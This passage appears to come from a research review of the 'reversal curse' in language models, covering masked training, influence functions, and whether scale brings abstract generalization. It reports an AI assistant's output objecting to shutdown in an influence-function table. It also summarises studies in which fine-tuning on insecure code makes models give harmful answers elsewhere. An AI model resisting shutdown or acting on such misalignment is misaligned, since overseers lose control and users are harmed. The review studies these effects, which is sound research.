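The two objectives were BERT's original one, with attention in both directions, and the masked fine-tuning that Pan and colleagues developed for ordinary models. Training included both orders for most, or at least a large share, of the facts in each collection of codes or celebrities, to show that the relation could be reversed. The test facts appeared only in the forward order. The table gives reversal accuracy in percent. The last column is for training in which the model never had to fill in A for any test fact.

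| Facts | BERT-style training | Masked fine-tuning | A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple codes | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

Next-token prediction scored near zero on all three. For the codes, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch. For the other two, they used BERT-Large (340 million parameters) for BERT-style training and Gemma 3 4B for masked fine-tuning. BERT-Large did much better than Gemma, which is about twelve times its size, but the two also differ in pretraining, attention and masking rate. The comparison therefore can't show that two-way attention is better or that larger models benefit less.

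The most informative result, in the last column, is that models trained without A ever being hidden got no better at producing A from B, even though they saw A and B together in every training text and learned to predict other parts of the sentence. In masked fine-tuning, the model even had to write A, but it could copy A from the prompt without using B.

The same limit applied in the forward direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked model on "A > B", hiding A and the relation but always leaving B visible. The model then scored 0% when it had to complete "A >" with B. They call this a prediction bias. Common fine-tuning methods could have a similar effect, because they train a model to predict the answers in a conversation but not the questions.

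The successful models could tell which relation a prompt expressed, so they had learned more than a loose association between A and B. When B appeared in the wrong role, as in "B >" instead of "B <", they never answered A.

The researchers looked for a shared representation of each fact and its reversal by comparing the models' internal states just before the answer, using 20 such pairs. The forward and reverse states might be close together if a model stored each fact once, but they were far apart in both kinds of model, often about as far apart as the states for unrelated facts.

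Two states can be far apart and still be related in a regular way, so Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the reverse state from the forward state and trained a linear classifier to distinguish this difference from the difference between two separate facts. With masked fine-tuning, the classifier could not tell reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. With BERT-style training, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same entity. The researchers conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries.

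This evidence is weaker than the accuracy results. As the researchers acknowledge, a linear classifier can't detect a nonlinear connection. The states they compared also come just before different answers, and a state that leads to "Daphne Barrington" has to differ from one that leads to the name of her film, even if both draw on a single stored fact.

The accuracy results show that masked training mostly adds training in the missing direction. The model learns to predict A from B because the objective rewards that prediction, and it fails without that reward. The model does generalize somewhat, since it is trained to fill a blank before B and can then produce A after B, sometimes with a different relation word. The theory of masked diffusion explains part of that transfer, but it does not show a model learning to predict A from B from training only to predict B from A, which is the inference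 at issue in the reversal curse.

### Cost and scale

Masked training is harder than next-token prediction because the model has to learn many more kinds of prediction from the same text. Nie and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much computation as next-token prediction to reach the same likelihood. They argue that likelihood is a poor measure of practical performance. Their masked diffusion model, LLaDA, did about as well on six tasks as next-token models trained with similar computation.

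Diffusion models may have the advantage when text is scarce. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that ordinary models do better at first, but diffusion models overtake them given enough computation. The diffusion models could train on the same text up to 100 times with almost as much benefit as from fresh text, compared with about 4 times for ordinary models. This would help a developer who has run out of new text, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the reverse of a fact it is trained on only once.

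None of these reversal experiments used masked training at frontier scale. The largest model trained this way was Llama 13B, and the largest diffusion model was LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens, about five times LLaDA's total. *Mask Is What DLLM Needs* (2026) cites work on LLaDA2.0, which scales diffusion models to 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning LLaDA2.0 on the invented celebrities would test reversal in a diffusion model more than ten times LLaDA's size. For ordinary models, masked fine-tuning of all four Gemma 3 sizes on the same facts would show whether the remedy works better as models grow.

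## Whether the curse refutes the claim that scale brings abstract generalization

Researchers have measured several ways in which larger language models generalize more abstractly than smaller ones. A model generalizes abstractly when training changes its behavior on cases that share the meaning of the training examples but not their wording. The weak form of the claim that scale brings abstraction is that many kinds of abstract generalization improve as models gain parameters, and the universal form is that every kind does. The reversal curse can't refute the weak form, which allows exceptions. A single kind that fails to improve would refute the universal form, and the ability to reverse a fact is an obvious candidate.

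### Which training texts influence an answer

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, asked how a model's output would change if its training set contained one more copy of a given text. Retraining a large model for every text would cost far too much, so they estimated the effect. Let f be the log probability of the output and L(z) the loss on the training text z. The estimate is

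influence(z) = −∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here G is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that makes the inverse stable. Without the inverse, the formula would be the product of gradients from the weight-update account of the curse.

The researchers applied the method to models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For each output, they scanned millions of pretraining texts and read the most influential ones. The table gives examples from the smallest and largest models.

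| Output | Influential texts, 810 million | Influential texts, 52 billion |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant objects to being shut down | Texts with words such as "continue" and "existing" | Science fiction about a lonely ship's computer; a man close to death in a desert |
| An assistant refuses to trade harmlessness for helpfulness | A comment containing "a race to the bottom" | An article on designing the goals of AI agents |
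| A joke account of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | Texts with keywords such as "Nickelback" | Political satire and fake news |
| A worked sum about selling clips | A legal text about elevator clips | A worked example about average numbers of friends |
| A binary search with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats A, B and C | A binary search in another programming language |

The difference was smaller for simple facts. When the output was the name of the usual measure of inflation, the most influential texts often contained the answer even for the smallest model.

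These comparisons depend on how the researchers read selected examples, but the researchers also ran a more systematic test across languages. They took the ten English texts with the most influence on each of two English outputs, translated the outputs into Korean and Turkish, and measured how much the same English texts influenced the translations. This influence was almost absent in the smallest model and grew steadily with model size.

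Grosse and colleagues conclude that larger models "consistently generalize at a more abstract level than smaller models", but they report word order as an exception. They invented the sentence "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" and calculated how much various training sentences would raise the probability of the name. Rewordings had a strong influence when the name came after the description, but the influence dropped sharply when the name came first. Deleting the description from the name-first sentences made no further difference, so the little influence that remained came from the name itself and not from its link to the presidency. This matches the celebrity experiment, in which training raised the probability of the right name no more than that of a random one.

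Order mattered for translation too. For a prompt with an English passage followed by its Mandarin translation, nearly all of the 100 most influential texts also put the English first. Grosse and colleagues report that putting the Mandarin first reduced these texts' influence by at least a factor of ten, and they saw the same trend at different model sizes. In their published example, the influence fell only from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so the English translation after it added little. Larger models in this series made more use of English texts when answering in Korean, but they were still sensitive to the order of the languages in a translation.

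Influence functions estimate the effect of a small change to a trained model. They would miss a reorganization of the model during training, and Grosse and colleagues say that models might learn to generalize across word orders through such a reorganization. Their study also examined only the feed-forward layers. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests, partly because a change in a model's weights need not produce a matching change in its behavior. This criticism applies equally to the finding that abstraction grows with scale and the finding that influence is sensitive to word order. Fine-tuning experiments have independently confirmed the sensitivity to word order, so the growth in abstraction needs other evidence more.

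### Acting on a description

Some of that evidence comes from the project in which researchers came across the reversal curse. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German. The models then received an English question addressed to Pangolin. To succeed, they had to answer in German, although the prompt didn't mention German and the training data contained no examples of Pangolin's answers.

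Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 175B averaged 2% across the seven chatbots' tasks. After fine-tuning on 300 identical copies of each description, it scored at most 6%, which the researchers attributed to noise. With 300 different paraphrases of each description, it scored 17%. When the training set also included examples of other chatbots following their descriptions, accuracy rose with model size in both the GPT-3 and first Llama families.

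In a harder version, the prompt named the chatbot's company instead of the chatbot. The model had to combine two facts from separate documents, that the company Latent had released Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. Llama 13B scored highest, at 9%.

Part of the improvement with size came from larger models being better at the tasks themselves, not at learning from documents. Some of the tasks are hard, such as giving a country's international calling code, and smaller models did worse on the tasks even with the description in the prompt. Size helped mainly with acting on a chatbot's description, since the smallest model did as well as the largest when it only had to recall the description and had enough training data.

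*Connecting the Dots* (2024) extends this research to information scattered across the training data. It reports that models can infer the underlying structure and describe it in words.

The chatbot tests never required a reversal. The model went from the company to the chatbot and from the chatbot to its behavior, and the training documents supported both steps in that order. A few paraphrases put the behavior first, as in "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", but the researchers never asked the model which chatbot speaks German. When they tested the opposite direction with a sentence about an invented mayor, the model failed.

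### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful behavior can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. These questions share almost no wording with the training data, so this too is abstract generalization.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that training on insecure code increases misalignment more in larger models. Across 13 models, the correlation between size and the increase in misalignment was 0.67 (p = 0.012). The increase was 3.74 points on the study's scale for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, and 2.38 for GPT-4o. It was close to zero for the smallest models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-OSS-20B became slightly less misaligned. The correlation is fragile because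 it depends mostly on models with more than 200 billion parameters. Two of the three largest increases come from versions of the same DeepSeek model, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o.

The same paper cites a comparison within the Qwen3 family. After training on medical data, the 32-billion-parameter model showed emergent misalignment in about 42% of cases, compared with 0% to 9% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

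*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) reports no clear relationship with size in eight open models. Fine-tuning made all eight less coherent. The share of coherent answers fell by about 27 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 23 in Ministral-3-14B, which left fewer answers to judge, and those may not have been representative. Another model hardly changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method has less effect on its unusual architecture. Such differences could hide a size trend, or produce a false one in a study of 13 models.

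*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a steadier trend across six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers repeatedly trained each model on its own responses to harmful requests, which it had produced when given the word "Excellent" as a fixed cue. Misalignment increased more at each larger size, while the smallest model improved slightly. However, the smaller models were more willing to comply with harmful requests from the start, so they had less room to get worse. The training also used harmful requests directly, so the result does not show narrow training spreading to unrelated behavior.

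How emergent misalignment changes with model size is less certain than the gains on the chatbot tasks. The weak form of the claim doesn't depend on such a trend, but the universal form would be in doubt if there were none, regardless of the results on reversal.

### The argument against the universal form

The argument that the reversal curse refutes the universal form has three premises:

1. Answering a reverse question about a fact trained only in the forward direction is a kind of abstract generalization.
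2. Models do not get better at this as they get larger.
3. The tests were good enough to show an improvement if there had been one.

If all of these are true, at least one kind of abstract generalization does not improve with model size. The quality of the tests matters because the evidence is that larger and smaller models perform alike, and a bad test would show that even if they differed.

### Whether reversing a fact is abstract generalization

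Language models learn to predict what people write, so a model could have inferred that Daphne Barrington directed the film and still not output that statement. Berglund and colleagues reply that a good predictor of text should also predict the reversed statement.

Even under a stronger version of the objection, Barrington is a better guess than a random name when the prompt gives Barrington's description. In the celebrity experiment, all 30 paraphrases of a name-first fact began with the name, so a model might have learned that texts in this collection never put Barrington's description first. But the test prompt, however unusual, already starts with the description, and the model only has to continue it with a name.

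People also have trouble with reversal. They recite the alphabet more slowly backward than forward, and psychologists have found that lists are harder to recall in reverse. Berglund and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Shu-Chen Li and Stephan Lewandowsky in which changing the visual and spatial features of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that people use different processes for the two. Other primates often fail to transfer what they have learned from one temporal order to the other. If brains also find reversal hard, the difficulty may depend more on how memory works than on abstraction.

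However, a list has no meaning that stays the same when its order is reversed. Someone who recites the alphabet backward has to reproduce a sequence, whereas someone who has read that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space only has to use that fact to answer who the first woman in space was. Most people can do that easily. Berglund and colleagues know of no order effect in people as extreme as the one in their models, which showed no ability to reverse.

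Owain Evans, who managed the project, suggested more speculatively on LessWrong that people too may learn in one direction, but make up for it by rehearsing. Someone learning the Spanish word for "house" might repeat "casa, house, casa, house" and so practice both orders. People may also recall a fact in its original order and rearrange it in working memory. If this is right, human reversal is more like the remedies of adding reversed text or thinking before answering than like a single update to a model's weights. A fairer comparison would give people invented facts in one order, keep them too busy to rehearse, and test them later in both orders.

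The most serious objection is that the models already have the relevant abstraction and the curse is a failure of retrieval. Even the smallest GPT-3 could reverse almost any statement in its prompt, so it had evidently learned how "A is B" relates to "B is A". In Wang and Sun's experiments, networks could also reverse facts when each entity had a single vector. On this view, a larger model lacks a way to get from B to the stored fact, and its failure is no evidence about how abstractly it understands the relation.

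This objection succeeds if the universal claim is about a model's internal representations, because a model could represent a fact well and still fail to retrieve it when asked the reverse question. But the evidence that abstraction grows with size is mostly about outputs. A larger model counts as more abstract because English training affects its answers in Korean, or because a description changes how it responds to a question. By the same standard, if learning a fact does not affect a model's answer to the reverse question, the model has failed to generalize, whatever the internal cause.

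### Whether larger models do better

Controlled tests of reversal found no consistent improvement from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and none has gone higher. That range may be too narrow to reveal an effect of size. For emergent misalignment, an earlier study cited in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found no significant effect of size between 1 and 32 billion parameters, but newer results put the largest increases above 200 billion.

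In 2023, a commenter on LessWrong responded to a post titled *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, which contained the introduction to the researchers' paper. The commenter expected that a future general AI told "A is B" would also know that "B is A", but warned that this ability might not appear gradually. It could come from a sudden change during scaling or from a new algorithm. The commenter described facts in current networks as "denormalized", a term from database design that another commenter illustrated with a database that stores the same address separately for each member of a family. A more unified model would store each fact once and use that entry for every question about it.

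There is no direct evidence of such a change. The explanations based on weight updates do not predict one either, though their proofs cover only very small networks. The evidence indicates that, up to 175 billion parameters, larger models are not noticeably better at reversing fine-tuned facts.

Whether the reversal curse refutes the claim that scale brings abstract generalization depends on what the claim means. If it means that every kind of abstract generalization improves whenever a model gets much larger, a lack of improvement across a 500-fold range of model sizes is a counterexample. If it means only that every kind improves eventually, no such result can refute it, because improvement could still appear in a model larger than any tested. But that version is of little use, since it doesn't predict what the next larger model will be able to do.

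GPT-5 has a fairly small gap on real facts, and the larger Gemma 3 models have higher reverse scores. These results do not establish whether scale brings abstract generalization, because larger models may have learned more facts in both orders.

### Whether the tests could have shown an improvement

With only 30 facts, the main comparison of model sizes can't rule out slow improvement with scale. Berglund and colleagues also acknowledge that negatives are generally hard to prove, since models might avoid the curse in some setting nobody has tried.

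The chatbot tasks suggest how large an improvement we should expect if the universal claim is true. The largest GPT-3 reached 17% on them, compared with 2% without fine-tuning. The celebrity experiment would easily have detected a gain that large, since 17% accuracy on name-first facts would have meant about 51 correct answers to 300 reverse questions, ten for each fact. The average accuracy was 0.0%. Strict scoring doesn't explain this, because the expected answers were names, and the model reproduced names exactly in 96.7% of cases when they had followed the description in training.

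This comparison is unusually close. All seven researchers behind the celebrity experiment had also worked on *Taken out of context*, and in both projects they fine-tuned GPT-3 models on paraphrased descriptions of invented subjects. The chatbot experiment used more paraphrases, though, with 300 per description instead of 30. Its tasks also gave larger models more opportunity to benefit from general skill. Reversing a statement takes very little skill, since the smallest model did it almost perfectly when the statement was in the prompt.

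The influence estimates provide another check because they use a different method and concern pretrained models. But the published comparison of word orders uses only a few sentences and does not measure how a reverse effect might change with model size, so a small upward trend could also have gone unnoticed.

The argument therefore counts against a universal claim only if that claim predicts substantial gains from size within the tested range. The claim could still hold if the gains are too small to detect or appear only above 175 billion parameters.

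### The debate on LessWrong

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued in the same LessWrong discussion that the curse is an artifact of one-way training. Models such as GPT-3 predict later text from earlier text because developers chose to train them that way, and neural networks can also learn to predict in the other direction. Gwern compared this to the alphabet song, which children could probably sing backward easily if they had practiced it that way as often. If reversed training text fixed the problem, the experiments would show only that two-way training is better than one-way.

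Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, was not surprised by the result either. He compared a stored fact to an entry in a lookup table that works in only one direction.

Gwern also doubted that the failure matters. A model can learn the answer to a common question directly, because the training text will contain it in the right order, and failing to answer a rare question does little harm. More generally, Gwern argued that when a model falls short of a logical ideal but performs no worse at anything useful, the ideal may be wrong.

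Evans agreed with much of this but replied that popular questions are not the only ones that matter. Someone using a model for scientific research may depend on a fact that is new, or that most people have overlooked or misunderstood, and that may appear in very few documents. Evans was also less interested in reversal itself than in which conclusions models can draw from their training documents without the premises in the prompt. This matters for safety because a model might learn about its own situation in the same way. Since models can combine facts from two documents, it is useful to know which apparently simpler inferences they cannot make.

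Later experiments gave each side some support. As Gwern expected, models trained on reversed text or with masking could answer reverse questions about the facts covered in that training. But the model that Golovneva and colleagues pretrained on reversed text still could not reverse new facts it learned through ordinary training.

Gwern's argument narrows what the curse can prove. The tests showed that more parameters did not make up for one-way training, which leaves open how larger networks would do with a different training objective. A defender of the universal claim could therefore restrict it to models trained to predict text in all directions, but would then need evidence that those models get better at reversal as they grow. Masked models have so far been compared at too few sizes to show a trend.

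Gwern also suggested testing whether the failure limits scaling by pretraining models with and without reversed text and comparing how their performance improves with size. Gwern thought it plausible but unlikely that models trained without reversed text would do well until they had learned to answer the common questions, and then fall behind. Golovneva and colleagues used only one model size for their reversed pretraining, so their results can't show whether the failure limits scaling.

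### How scale could help with everything except reversal

What a model learns in training may carry over to new prompts through features they share with the training prompts, without creating a new path from B to A. Larger models could then generalize more abstractly in many ways while the curse stayed the same.

Grosse and colleagues suggest a mechanism of this kind. When a model reads "The first President of the United States was", it processes the phrase from the lowest layers upward and works out the exact words "George Washington" in the top layers. A sentence that names Washington first trains the lower layers on Washington and the top layers on the presidency. The layers don't share weights, so an update to one does not directly change another. They also found that the most abstract patterns of influence tended to be in the middle layers, while the influence on simple factual completions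 was concentrated in the upper ones.

The one-matrix model from the weight-update account can express the same idea. Let h(x) stand for the model's representation of a whole prompt x, instead of a single token. If all vectors have length 1, a training step of size η on prompt x with answer B changes the score of B on a new prompt x′ by roughly

Δs(B | x′) ≈ η h(x) · h(x′)

The gain on the new prompt depends on how similar the model's representations of the two prompts are. Suppose x is an English question about what Daphne Barrington directed, and x′ is the same question in Korean. If the similarity is 0.1 in a small model, the Korean question gets a tenth of the English question's gain. In a larger model that represents the questions by their meaning, the similarity might be 0.8, and the Korean question would then get most of the gain.

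For the reverse question, the change is

Δs(A | x_B) ≈ η (u_A · u_B)(h(x_A) · h(x_B))

where x_A is the prompt about Barrington, x_B is the prompt about her film, and u_A and u_B are the output vectors for the two answers. Representing meaning better does not make this product larger. A director and a film are different things, and a model that understands the difference has no reason to represent them alike. Scale could therefore increase the first quantity and leave the second near zero.

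Emergent misalignment fits this account if harmful answers to different questions have something in common inside the model. Training on insecure code would then make many kinds of harmful output more likely whenever the prompt, like the training prompts, is a request to an assistant. This doesn't require the model to recover a training prompt from its answer.

This explanation is only a sketch, since it treats the representations as fixed while the model learns, and a deep network could reorganize them. It also explains known results, so its value depends on what else it predicts. Its main prediction is that within one set of models trained on the same facts, larger models should better transfer what they learn in the forward direction to new wordings and languages, but the right name should still gain no advantage when the question is reversed. The similarity of two prompts before fine-tuning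 should also predict how much learning transfers between them. Reversal should succeed only where something specific links A to B inside the model, as the shared family names may have done in Kim and colleagues' networks.

### An experiment that would test this

Researchers could fine-tune the six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 invented facts, each written in English with the name first, choosing the training settings for each size. They would then ask about the facts in new English wordings and in Korean. To test the reverse direction, they would give each model the description and compare the probabilities it assigns to the right name and a random name. Adding a model with more than 200 billion parameters would cover the range in which emergent misalignment seems to increase most.

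The larger number of facts would make the test much more sensitive. If the results varied from fact to fact about as much as they did for GPT-3, 1,000 facts would reduce the standard error of the average gap from about 0.6 to 0.1. A single run would then have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.3, where the right name is only a third more likely than the random one.

The researchers could also measure the test's sensitivity by teaching the models a separate group of facts, with one in every 30 sentences stating the fact in reverse. If the models favored the correct name for these facts but not for the facts taught in only one direction, it would be hard to attribute the flat result to an insensitive test.

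If Korean accuracy rose with size and the reverse gap stayed at zero, the idea of shared features would pass its main test, and the universal claim would fail on much better evidence than 30 facts can provide. If both rose together, the idea would be wrong, and the 2023 results would probably have missed a real but small trend. If the reverse gap stayed at zero up to 32 billion parameters and appeared only in the largest model, that would suggest a threshold, but researchers would need several models above 200 billion parameters to rule out a peculiarity of that one model.
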